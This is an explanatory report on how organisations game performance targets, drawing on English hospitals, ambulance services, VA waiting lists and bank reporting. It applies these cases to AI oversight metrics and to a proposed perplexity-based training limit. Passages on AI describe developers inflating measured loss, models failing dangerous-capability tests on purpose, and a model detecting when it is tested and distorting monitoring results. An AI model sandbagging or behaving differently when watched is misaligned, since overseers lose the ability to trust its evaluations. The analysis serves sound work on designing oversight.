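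Christopher Hood, a political scientist who studied English targets, described three forms of gaming. Ratchet effects occur when a government bases next year's target on this year's result. For example, a surgical unit that could do 120 operations does only 105, because 120 would become the new minimum. Threshold effects occur when everyone faces the same pass mark. Those already above it have no reason to improve and may slacken, and attention goes to the cases nearest the line. Output distortion occurs when staff improve the reported result without improving what matters, by falsifying records, reclassifying cases or neglecting whatever the target leaves out.

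### English hospitals

In 2000 the government announced that the longest permitted wait for a planned hospital admission in England would fall in steps from 18 months to six by December 2005. From 2001 it also rated each hospital from zero to three stars, mostly on whether it met targets. Three stars brought public praise and more freedom from central control. The health secretary called the 12 hospitals with no stars in the first year the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. At one zero-star hospital, according to Bevan and Hamblin, nurses asked for changing rooms because strangers were accosting them in the street when they were in uniform.

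Waits fell quickly, and in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Hood accept that reported performance improved dramatically, including in emergency departments, which had to admit, discharge or transfer nearly all patients within four hours. They also collected evidence of gaming. When the government announced that it would judge emergency departments on one particular week, many hospitals brought in temporary staff for that week. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the four hours were counted from when a patient came through the door. At Bristol Eye Hospital, managers met a target for new appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost some of their sight. The follow-up appointments correspond almost exactly to the neglected task that Holmström and Milgrom describe.

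For 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients had left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but that seems unlikely to explain all of a 19-point gap. Nobody could have detected the gap from the hospitals' figures alone.

### The eight-minute ambulance

The ambulance target looked much harder to abuse. Services had to reach 75% of "category A" calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. There was a good medical reason for the time limit. In Scottish data that Bevan and Hamblin cite, only 6% of people whose hearts stopped outside hospital survived to go home. The researchers estimated that 8% would survive if help arrived within eight minutes, and 10% if it arrived within five.

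All four countries of the United Kingdom adopted the target, but only England included it in star ratings, from 2002. A service that reached fewer than 65% of these calls in time got no stars. The table gives the number of English services, out of about 31, that met each standard.

| Standard | Role in the ratings | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls in 8 minutes | Major | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
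| 95% of category A calls in 14 minutes (19 in rural areas) | Major | 19 | 24 | 22 | 21 | 25 |
| 95% of less urgent calls in 14 or 19 minutes | Minor, dropped in 2004 | 13 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| 75% of less urgent calls in 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Services improved most where the penalties for failure were heaviest. The fall in the third row suggests that urgent and less urgent calls competed for the same ambulances, though the last figure covers only the six months after the government dropped that target.

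Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement, the regulator at the time, then looked at the recorded times. In an honest record, the number of calls declines unevenly as response times get longer, and nothing special happens at eight minutes. In several services there was a bulge or a sharp spike just below eight minutes and a gap just above. The inspectors fitted a line to the calls that took between seven and eight minutes, used it to predict how many should have taken between eight and nine, and compared that with the actual number. They concluded that staff had "corrected" times by hand in about a third of services. (One service had a spike at every whole minute. That was only rounding.)

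The commission estimated that the worst of these corrections had improved a service's result by at most 6%, compared with real gains of up to 20% since 1999, so most of the improvement in speed seems to have been genuine. But that estimate covers only altered times, and the definition of the calls was a bigger weakness. Each service decided for itself which calls were category A, and the share of emergency calls in that category varied fivefold between services. If a service reaches 200 of its 300 category A calls in time, its result is 67%. If the control room then reclassifies 35 of the late calls as less urgent, the result rises to 200 out of 265, or 75%, although no ambulance has arrived any sooner. Staff at many services alleged that control rooms did this. The commission found firm evidence of it only once, although a government audit in 2006 found that six of 31 services had misreported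 their response times, in some cases by this method.

Elsewhere in the United Kingdom, the same target had little effect. Wales missed it, then also missed the lower targets its government set, 65% in 2004 and 60% in 2005. Scotland stayed below 60%, and Northern Ireland reached 51% in 2005–06. Spending doesn't explain the difference, since Wales spent more per person than rural English services did. Differences in call categories don't explain it either, at least for Wales, where auditors calculated that using the English categories would have added only 0.6% to the number of category A calls. Even if every English service had gained six percentage points by altering recorded times, England would still have been about nine points ahead.

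Bevan and Hamblin conclude that performance measures work only if they can damage the reputations of poor performers. Bevan had helped to develop the star ratings, so he had some stake in that conclusion. The ratings included no measure of whether patients survived, so it is uncertain how many lives the faster ambulances saved.

### The veterans' waiting lists

American veterans' hospitals had a target of seeing patients within 14 days. They measured the wait from the veteran's "desired date", which a clerk typed in. A clerk could find the first free slot, perhaps three months away, and enter it as the desired date, so that the recorded wait was zero.

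In 2014, whistleblowers at the Veterans Affairs hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, said staff were hiding long waits. The department's inspector general checked a sample of 226 new patients. According to the hospital's figures, they had waited 24 days on average for a first appointment, and 43% had waited longer than the 14-day target. The inspectors found that the average wait was 115 days and that about 84% had waited longer than the target. They found about 1,700 other veterans who were waiting for care but weren't on the official list. Eric Shinseki, the secretary of veterans affairs, resigned at the end of May. Early reports said 40 veterans had died while waiting, but the inspector general could not establish that the delays had caused any deaths.

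The department's own audit concluded that the hospitals could never have met the 14-day target with demand growing as it was. This may be why their numbers were so much further from the truth than the English ones. An English ambulance service could get closer to its target by buying vehicles and changing shifts, but when no amount of effort will reach a target, an organization can only appear to meet it by misreporting its numbers.

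### Evidence that targets did more good than harm

Several careful studies found large improvements and few side effects, although the scandals get the most attention.

*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared planned hospital care in England with that in Scotland, which kept its old guarantees and didn't fire managers or publish each hospital's waiting times. It measured the English policy's effect by how much more waits fell in England than in Scotland over the same period. The estimated average effect was 13 days, and the longest waits fell by much more. English hospitals also treated more planned patients. The researchers looked for the damage that Holmström and Milgrom's model gives reason to fear, and found no apparent loss in emergency care or in the quality of treatment. They did find that hospitals had suspended patients or removed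 them from waiting lists, though apparently without harm to their health.

*Space, place and (waiting) time*, a history of British waiting-list policy, says that hospitals met their targets by treating people who had waited longest ahead of more urgent cases. But Propper and colleagues tested for such reordering and found no evidence of it. Their comparison is better evidence of what hospitals generally did, although it wouldn't rule out reordering at a few hospitals like Bristol's.

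Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009), in *Naming & Shaming*, used Wales as the comparison instead. England and Wales had similar policies, hospital structures and resources until 2001, so the main difference afterwards was how they treated hospitals that failed. LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, a 2014 summary of Bevan's research, reports that Scotland later caught up with England after strengthening accountability for its own targets. Scotland's improvement makes it less likely that something peculiar to England produced the first result.

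Steven Kelman and John Friedman used English hospital data to test whether the four-hour emergency target had led hospitals to divert effort from other work or to game the target. In a 2009 paper, they reported large reductions in waits and no evidence of either effect.

In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) later did find distortion, using individual patient records from 2011 to 2013. Departures spiked sharply right at four hours, much like the spike that had exposed the ambulance services. Compared with their estimate of what would have happened without the target, affected patients waited 19 minutes (8%) less. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more people to wards. Many of these extra admissions were made only to stop the clock, and they cost the government money. But deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among the affected patients.

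Deaths come from official mortality statistics, which a hospital under pressure can't easily edit. The estimate assumes that the patients whom staff hurried through were otherwise like the rest, and the researchers could check this only for characteristics in the data. If they are right, the spike in emergency departments came mostly from faster treatment, although the same kind of spike in an ambulance control room came from false records. A cluster of results just inside a threshold is a reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to establish whether anyone cheated.

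Ed Gerrish's 2016 meta-analysis combined 2,188 estimates from 49 studies of performance management in public organisations, including many outside health care. It found a small positive effect on average, with larger effects where managers followed recommended practice. That average is probably a fair summary of the field, but it is a poor guide to any one kind of agency. Where a study measures success with the agency's own figures, successful gaming will also appear as improvement.

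### Which designs held up better

The evidence that gaming happens is much better than the evidence about how to prevent it. None of these studies compared, say, audited hospitals with unaudited ones. They do show how people discovered the gaming, which was nearly always through a source the organisation didn't control: the patient survey in England, the inspector general's sample in Phoenix, and the whistleblowers who prompted several of the investigations.

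One audit isn't enough to stop gaming. In 2003 the English inspectors named Wiltshire's ambulance service one of the worst offenders, yet between April 2005 and July 2006, under new leadership, its control room changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls. Tenbensel and colleagues, in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, found that New Zealand hospitals got better at gaming their target the longer it was in place, and that senior managers' strategies may have mattered far more than the morals of front-line staff.

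Several measures of the same outcome make gaming harder because someone has to fake them all consistently. Bevan and Hamblin would add two measures to ambulance response times, whether ambulances carry defibrillators and how often crews restart a stopped heart. If response times improve and the number of restarted hearts doesn't, an inspector knows to ask how the times improved. The English rules already had a simpler safeguard, the 14-minute target in the second row of the table. A service that gave up on a call after eight minutes would soon miss that target.

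Measuring the outcome itself helps but doesn't solve every problem. New York State has published death rates for heart surgery since 1989, adjusted for how sick the patients were, and by 1992 the state had the lowest adjusted rate in the country. Economists have argued that publishing the rates also gave surgeons a reason to turn away the most difficult patients. Similarly, a self-driving company could once reduce its disengagements by testing on easy streets.

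Hamblin and Shuker (2020) argue in *Beyond Targets* that tight central targets reflect a lack of trust in professionals and may have made it worse. They would rather have patients, local hospitals and central agencies agree on measures together. This is attractive where staff mostly want what the government wants. But the earlier ambulance study, which Hamblin co-wrote, gives a reason for doubt. It describes an experiment on 24 hospitals in Wisconsin, in which some had their results published, some received them privately and some got no report. The hospitals with published results made significantly more effort to improve than either of the other groups, and their managers were worried about reputation, not about losing patients.

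### Who controls the numbers about AI

LSE concludes that targets with sanctions can work when they accurately measure something important and are hard to manipulate, but may fail when they can only stand in for what matters, as in policing. It lists ambulance response times among the measures that work, though that assessment is generous. The table sorts some of the numbers about AI by how much of each number the company being judged controls. The last column is inference because AI has no equivalent of the comparison between England and Scotland.

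| Number | What the company controls | Who can check it without the company's help | Likely gaming under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | The rules, the detector and the count | Nobody | Banning many trivial offenders |
| Prevalence of harmful answers | The definition, the sample and the grader | Nobody, for private conversations | Moving borderline cases out of the definition |
| Developer's own safety tests | The choice of test and the version of the model tested | Outside testers, once they have the same version | Training on similar questions |
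| Critical safety incidents | The investigation and the first judgement on the threshold | Victims and the press, if the harm is visible | Finding that an event falls just short |
| Robotaxi crashes | The description of the crash | Police, insurers and other drivers | Omitting crashes without witnesses |
| Insurance claims and hospital records | Very little | Whoever holds the records | Disputing that AI was the cause |

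The prevalence estimate is a good measure of risk, but it is near the top of this table with the ban totals because a company decides which answers are harmful as freely as an English control room decided which calls were category A. The numbers at the bottom are hard to game, but readers can learn little from them about most uses of AI, because a chatbot's bad advice seldom leads to an insurance claim.

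Some of the English methods would work poorly for AI. Inspectors could find altered times because each service had thousands of calls on either side of eight minutes. A few AI developers releasing a few models a year produce too little data for a spike to be visible. California will receive many hard-braking reports from self-driving cars, but only for events above its limit, so it won't be able to see whether events cluster just below it. To run this test, a regulator has to collect data from both sides of the limit.

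A company may also prefer a low score. On a test of whether a model can help build a weapon, failure looks safe, and anyone can fail a test on purpose. A hospital had to find some way to improve its figure, and often the easiest way was to treat people sooner. Gaming therefore seems easier on these AI tests than it was in health care.

### A limit based on perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a number of this sort in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. It comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. The model's loss on *N* tokens is

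*L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N*

where each *p* is the probability it gave to the token that really came next. Perplexity is *e^L*. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower is better. In a passage that Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone.

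Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), one is that changes such as a different training method could make the loss look worse without weakening the model, so a developer could avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing.

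A developer could raise its model's measured loss without making its products worse. It could cut the probability of every right token by 14% and assign the difference to a meaningless symbol that its products filter out. The loss would rise by −ln 0.86, or about 0.15. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, so this trick would hide nearly a year of progress. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a cruder example. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any test text containing that letter. An auditor would catch either of these. Larsen and colleagues worry more about cases where it is unclear what counts as gaming, such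 as a company changing how it splits text into tokens.

That choice already makes the companies' figures hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, and the one that splits it into 130 has a loss of 0.69. OpenAI also measures its loss on text from its own codebase, so nobody else can check the result. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

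Kaplan also objects that loss doesn't reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn by trial and reward. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. If a limit covers only pretraining, companies will also put more effort into the later stage, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. This is Holmström and Milgrom's argument applied to a penalty instead of a bonus.

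Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If this result holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity might at best halve the speed of progress. But those models were released without such a limit. With one in place, companies would work harder on everything it didn't cover, which could change the relationship between perplexity and capability, as Goodhart described.

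All of these objections are predictions, since no company has yet worked under such a limit. Kaplan also works for a competitor, and he judges the models by Anthropic's own index. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and had asked for other measurements alongside it. Even so, the objection about gaming seems right, because perplexity is only a proxy for danger, and the company being judged produces the number and would want it to look bad.

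Kaplan's suggested remedy resembles what Bevan and Hamblin wanted for ambulances. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan would combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies to verify them. More measures will help only if they fail in different ways, and a model that detects when it is being tested could distort both the capability score and the monitoring tests.

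A number can also lose its meaning without any gaming. The three American state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. 凤凰网 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took less than that, many of them far less. Companies trying to stay just under the threshold would probably have landed close to it, so better training methods are a more likely explanation than evasion. The effect on the law could be much the same as with evasion, because the definition no longer appears to cover some of the models it was written for.

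Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on perplexity, because it would slow development for a while and the industry could fix the rules as people found ways around them. They want auditors to read the training code and data, and to try to bring out any abilities the developer had hidden by retraining the model. Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify who would judge whether a company had stayed within the limit.

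## What reporting costs, and when more reports tell less

Using several measures makes gaming harder, but each one costs money because staff must collect and check the data and fill in forms, and officials must read them. American hospitals have reported measures like this for far longer than AI companies, and researchers at one hospital have added up the cost.

### One hospital's bill

*The Volume and Cost of Quality Metric Reporting* (Saraswathula et al., 2023) examines the quality metrics that Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore reported to government and to independent rating organisations in 2018. It estimates the hours and pay that each kind of metric required, based on interviews with the staff involved. The hospital reported 162 metrics, which took 108,478 hours, or about a year's work for 54 full-time employees. This cost $5.04 million in staff time plus about $600,000 in vendor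 fees. Those figures don't include any work to improve care. The totals and the last row below are calculated from the study's results.

| Source of the metric | Metrics | Staff cost per metric | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims the hospital already files | 96 | $37,554 | $3.6 million |
| Staff reading patients' charts | 26 | $33,871 | $0.9 million |
| Automatic reports from electronic health records | 4 | $1,902 | under $8,000 |
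| Other | 36 | about $15,000 | $0.5 million |

Hospital quality metrics drawn from billing records cost slightly more to report than those that required someone to read charts, even though the billing records already exist. Medical Economics' *Acute care hospitals spend billions on quality data reporting* (2023) gives the researchers' likely explanation. A code for a patient's other illnesses may not affect the bill but may greatly change a score that adjusts for how sick the patients were, so hospitals employ specialists to make the codes more complete. Some of this work makes the score more accurate, and some could be gaming, since a hospital whose patients look sicker on paper gets a better adjusted result. Usage totals from AI companies' billing records would be cheap to send to a regulator, but they could become more expensive to report once incident rates depended on them and companies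 began to argue over what counts as a conversation.

The comparison between kinds of metric is more useful than the total cost because all the metrics came from the same hospital. But four automatic metrics are too few to show that the hospital could produce the other 158 as cheaply. Johns Hopkins is also a large teaching hospital that spends $2.4 billion a year, about 0.2% of it on reporting. Saraswathula and colleagues extrapolated to more than 4,100 American hospitals and estimated a national cost in the billions. If every hospital spent as much as Johns Hopkins, the total would be $23 billion, which is surely too high. But an average of $500,000 per hospital would total $2 billion, so "billions" is plausible. The study didn't measure whether any of the 162 metrics made patients healthier.

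### When a bank fears a fine

A report can also make other reports less useful. American banks must file a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks like money laundering or another crime. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models what happens when the government punishes banks for missing such transactions.

The bank checks a transaction and gets a clue about whether it is laundering, but never certainty. It then decides whether to file a report, which is too short to convey everything the bank knows. The government uses the reports to choose what to investigate. If it prosecutes a case of laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank. It doesn't fine the bank for reporting an innocent customer. The bank therefore gains by reporting whenever

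*chance of laundering × chance that the government finds it anyway × fine > cost of a report*

Suppose 100 of 10,000 transactions are laundering and the bank's check is right 90% of the time. The check will flag 90 of the laundering transactions and 990 legitimate ones, so one flagged transaction in 12 is laundering. Only 10 of the other 8,920 are laundering. If a report costs $50 and the government finds 5% of unreported laundering, the bank will report the flagged transactions once the fine exceeds $12,000. It will also report all the others once the fine exceeds $892,000.

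With a fine between those amounts, the authority receives 1,080 reports. If it has the staff to investigate 500, it will find about 42 launderers. With a higher fine, it receives 10,000 reports, and 500 investigations find about five launderers, the same as if it had picked transactions at random. The bank has obeyed the law and reported truthfully, but the authority can no longer use its reports to decide which transactions to investigate.

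Cheaper reporting has the same effect as a higher fine. If software cut the cost of a report from $50 to $1, the bank would report everything at any fine above $17,840. Takáts suggests lower fines, a period without fines for banks that report well, or a fee for each report, which the government could return to the industry as a whole. Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* describes a 2026 American proposal, similar to the first suggestion, to concentrate enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures.

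The American evidence from the time fits the model. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, raised its fines for failures to file from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year after 2001. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then fell. But prosecutors may have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001, and a few years of national totals can't rule that out.

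Evidence from Italy is more encouraging about pressure on banks. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared how banks' reporting changed after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with Takáts's model, which predicts that pressure helps until it becomes excessive. A rise in reports is therefore not enough to show that banks are filing needless ones.

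The model's most doubtful assumption is that the authority learns nothing from a report except that the bank filed it. Real reports include names, amounts and a description, and investigators can search them. A report that is useless as a lead may still help two years later, when its subject turns up in another case. Extra reports do the most damage when someone has to read them all as they arrive.

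### What counts as use

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports. It also counts 21.5 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000, which banks must normally file whether or not anything looks wrong. The share of these reports that anyone uses depends on what counts as use. The table combines figures from FinCEN, the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), and *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by GAO, Congress's audit office.

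| Meaning of "use" | Figure |
|---|---|
| Someone searched the database | 63.9 million searches in the year |
| A bank report or similar filing existed on the main subject of an IRS criminal investigation | 88.6% of investigations opened |
| A filing started an IRS criminal investigation | 11.7% of investigations opened |
| Law enforcement opened the report in FinCEN's portal | 5.4% of cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023 |

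*28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, counts only investigations that a report started. Its figure of 275 is a little low, since The Washington Times (2025) gives 2,792 investigations for the year, and 11.7% of that is about 327. The difference hardly affects the paper's argument that reports mostly help after investigators already suspect someone and could get a warrant for the same records.

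With 21.5 million cash reports a year, many business owners will have one on file whether or not they have done anything wrong, so the IRS's 88.6% doesn't show how often a report helped. Its 11.7% doesn't either, because it leaves out any report that revealed a hidden account halfway through a case. A better measure would be how many cases would have failed or taken much longer without the reports, but GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies mostly didn't collect data connecting reports to case outcomes.

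The 11.7% and FinCEN's user survey could both be accurate, although Anthony also sees a contradiction between them. In the survey, 86% of respondents said they had found data used to open a new investigation or examination, and an investigator who opened one case in ten this way could honestly say so. The survey is weak for other reasons, including a response rate so low that FinCEN warned readers about it.

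The same uncertainty affects proposals to collect fewer reports, because the government can calculate how many reports a higher threshold would eliminate but not how many cases it would lose. The $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions dates from 1972. According to GAO, doubling it would have removed 65% of cash reports in 2018, and adjusting it fully for inflation would have removed at least 90% in every year since 2014. The IRS says 46% of its new investigations had a main subject with a cash report below $20,000. But some of those people probably also had larger transactions on file, and the IRS doesn't say how many of the cases needed the reports below $20,000.

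### How the American government counts paperwork

Federal law makes the same half of the calculation easier. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency that wants the same information from ten or more people or organisations must estimate the burden, as Congressional Research Service's *Burden and the Paperwork Reduction Act* (2024) explains:

*burden hours = respondents × responses per year × hours per response*

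If 30 AI developers each had to file four reports a year and each report took five hours, the burden would be 600 hours a year. The agency then converts the hours into money using wage rates and adds the cost of equipment and outside services. It can leave out work that developers would normally do without the requirement.

The White House budget office needs the estimate to decide whether to approve the form, so agencies must produce it before anyone has filled the form in, using past data or their own judgement. They must also explain the form's "practical utility", but the Act has no similar formula for that. Hours spent on different forms can be added together, but benefits are harder to count because they come later, often in another agency, and because a good decision usually rests on several pieces of information.

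Even estimates of the hours that reporting takes are often unreliable. GAO's *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018) examined 200 information collections and found that 76 had no estimate of what respondents' time was worth, although the budget office had approved them all. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies consulted the public beyond the required notices on 113 of the collections, but only six of those consultations covered the estimated hours.

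Niskanen Center's *How to fix the Paperwork Reduction Act* argues that the Act's review process also delays useful data collection, so much that agencies sometimes give up. The Act doesn't apply to state agencies, so it requires no burden estimate for the AI laws in California, New York or Illinois. It also wouldn't cover a one-off federal request to nine AI developers.

### Who pays for reports about AI

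California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, estimated that the state's Office of Emergency Services would need perhaps a few million dollars a year to handle reports and summaries. An earlier version of the bill gave the incident reports to the state's Department of Justice, which expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mostly on eight staff positions, according to Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025).

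Neither analysis estimates what companies would spend. There also appears to be no official estimate of what incident reporting alone costs companies under New York's RAISE Act or the EU's AI Act. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other developers already followed. If developers were already following these practices, much of the work SB 53 requires would not count as a burden under the federal definition. But the costs of a large developer that already publishes safety reports are a poor guide to what a smaller one would spend.

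Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, told the legislature that 15 days might not be enough to establish the facts of an incident. They called quarterly summaries unnecessary and a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and they wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation. The concern about the deadline is reasonable, but a state can solve it by accepting a short first report and a fuller one later. It is harder to remove the risk that a candid report will help someone sue the company.

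California addressed the cost objection mainly by limiting the heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, a threshold lawmakers raised from $100 million in an earlier draft. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents. The business groups objected to this threshold as well, because a small company can build a dangerous model. They are right about the danger, but the division seems sensible on cost, because the incident form is short and regular risk assessments require specialist staff.

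### One report for several authorities

European companies may have to report one event to several authorities on different forms. Slides from the Council of the European Union warn that this can discourage reporting and lead companies to fill in forms when they should be containing the incident. Reporting this way also produces data that authorities can't compare.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) accompanied two proposals that November. One became the law that has since postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, and the other included a single entry point for cybersecurity incidents, where a company could report once and have the information passed to every authority that needs it. The EU's cybersecurity agency would pay for the system, and companies would mainly have to train staff to use it. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting*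 lists six sets of rules that the proposal covered, and the AI Act was not among them. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association, asked for the Act to be added in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026). Adding it would make sense, since a break-in at an AI company could require reports under both the cybersecurity rules and the AI Act.

The American states could do this more easily, because their three laws already share a definition and a list of required items. One report filed by the shortest deadline could satisfy all three. It should carry a shared case number, or anyone adding up the states' yearly totals will count the same incident three times.

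### Confidential reports of near misses

Keeping near-miss reports confidential can reduce the legal and commercial cost of filing them. SB 53 already keeps developers' summaries of their internal risk assessments confidential, after lawmakers dropped a requirement to publish the assessments. Takáts's model is a reason not to impose large fines on companies that fail to report near misses. A company that searched its records as widely as Anthropic did, and feared a fine for missing something, could send the state thousands of doubtful cases, and AI could write the reports for almost nothing.

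Over-reporting is much less likely for SB 53's categories that require death, injury or enormous damage, because a company can usually tell whether those have happened. A confidential channel for near misses, with no fines, would remove companies' reason to file defensively, but it would also give them less reason to look for near misses. Some companies would report a lot and others almost nothing, so report counts would be useless for comparing them.

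### Cost per decision

An overseer choosing between metrics can divide the cost of each by the number of decisions it could change. Suppose a detailed report on a near miss costs the company and the state $5,000 in total, and 1,000 reports a year lead officials to act five times. The reports then cost $5 million a year, or $1 million per decision. If the state asked for details only on the 50 most serious cases, officials might still act four times, at a cost of $62,500 per decision. Collecting the other 950 reports would then cost $4.75 million and lead to one more decision. That expense would be justified if the decision prevented a disaster, but not if it only corrected a product's warning label.

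Any estimate of the burden of reporting should include the time officials spend on weak reports while better ones wait. Some metrics, such as incident counts and usage totals, also have to be judged together, because one may change a decision only when officials have the other.

*American College of Surgeons Operative Standards and Breast Cancer Outcomes*, a paper on cancer surgery, proposes a stricter test, under which hospitals would take on more reporting only when there is strong evidence that it improves patients' outcomes. For AI, this test would rule out nearly every new metric, since a metric has to be collected before anyone can have evidence of its effects. A regulator could instead require a new report for two or three years and then decide whether to keep it. Officials would have to record which reports changed a decision during that time, because otherwise the review could consider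 only the costs.

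## Whether overseers use the numbers they receive

Few agencies record which reports changed a decision. Researchers have instead asked officials which numbers they use, tested how politicians read a table, and tracked what governments did with results they had helped to produce. For AI, the evidence comes from a few cases in which a regulator had figures and acted or didn't.

### Four kinds of use

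Moynihan's *Measuring and Encouraging Performance Information Use in Government* distinguishes four ways officials use performance data. Suppose a state office receives crash rates from every robotaxi company each quarter. The use is purposeful if the office sends its inspectors to the company with the worst rate, because the data change how it does its job. The use is passive if the office does only the minimum the rules require, checking that every table has arrived and filing them. The use is political if the office quotes a falling crash rate at a budget hearing to justify its funding. Perverse use, which largely overlaps with gaming, occurs when pressure to look good leads staff to improve the figure in ways that defeat its purpose, such as reclassifying serious crashes as minor.

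Political use isn't always bad, since the office may spend the money it wins on more inspectors. Passive use is the hardest to detect from outside, because an office that ignores its tables can publish the same annual report as one that studies them.

### What federal managers say

The United States has for decades asked its officials whether overseers use the numbers they receive. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 (GPRA) made federal agencies set goals and measure progress towards them. The Bush administration later added the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), which the White House budget office used to grade nearly every federal program between 2003 and 2008.

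Moynihan and Lavertu (2012), in *Do Performance Reforms Change How Federal Managers Manage?*, tested whether GPRA or PART led managers to use performance data. They used GAO's 2000 and 2007 surveys of federal managers to compare those who had worked on either system with those who hadn't, adjusting for agency, seniority, freedom to make decisions and other differences. Managers who had worked on PART were 12.5 percentage points more likely to say they made heavy use of the data to refine their performance measures, but 3 points less likely to say they used it to reward staff. Work on either system was associated with more use of data to change work processes, and work on GPRA with more use in setting priorities, but neither was clearly associated with using data in decisions about money or staff.

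Moynihan and Lavertu argue that managers do the part that others can see, because a congressional committee can easily check whether a plan contains the goals it asked for but can rarely see whether a manager looked at the data before moving money. The paper counts all refining of measures as passive use, which is a little harsh, because replacing a bad measure is useful work. The comparison also isn't an experiment, so agencies may have given this work to managers who already liked data, in which case the systems' real effects were even smaller.

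GAO's *Evidence-Based Policymaking* (2021) reports the seventh of these surveys, which went to a random sample of 3,993 managers at 24 agencies in the second half of 2020. The response rate was 56%. The table gives the share of managers who said they used performance information to a "great" or "very great" extent, among those who had such information for their programs. The last row averages the answers to 11 questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

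| Use of performance information | 1997 | 2007 | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocating resources | 60% | 55% | 53% | 61% |
| Adopting new approaches or changing work processes | 65% | 51% | 46% | 60% |
| Taking corrective action | not asked | 57% | 56% | 67% |
| Index of use | none | 3.46 | 3.39 | 3.64 |

Between 1997 and 2017, managers reported having more performance information, but their use of it stayed flat or fell. Use then rose in 2020, and GAO did not examine why. The pandemic may have given managers more reason to look at data, and a law on the use of evidence that took effect in 2019 may also have contributed.

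The scores may also have risen because fewer uninterested managers answered, since the response rate in 2017 had been about 67%, according to GAO. But for this alone to explain the rise, the managers who dropped out would have needed an average score of about 2.1, and even the lowest-scoring agency in 2020 averaged 3.33. The increase is therefore probably real, at least in what managers say. It mostly reversed an earlier decline, because the 2020 figures for allocating resources and changing work processes are within the margin of error of the 1997 figures.

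### Meetings, leaders and the limits of surveys

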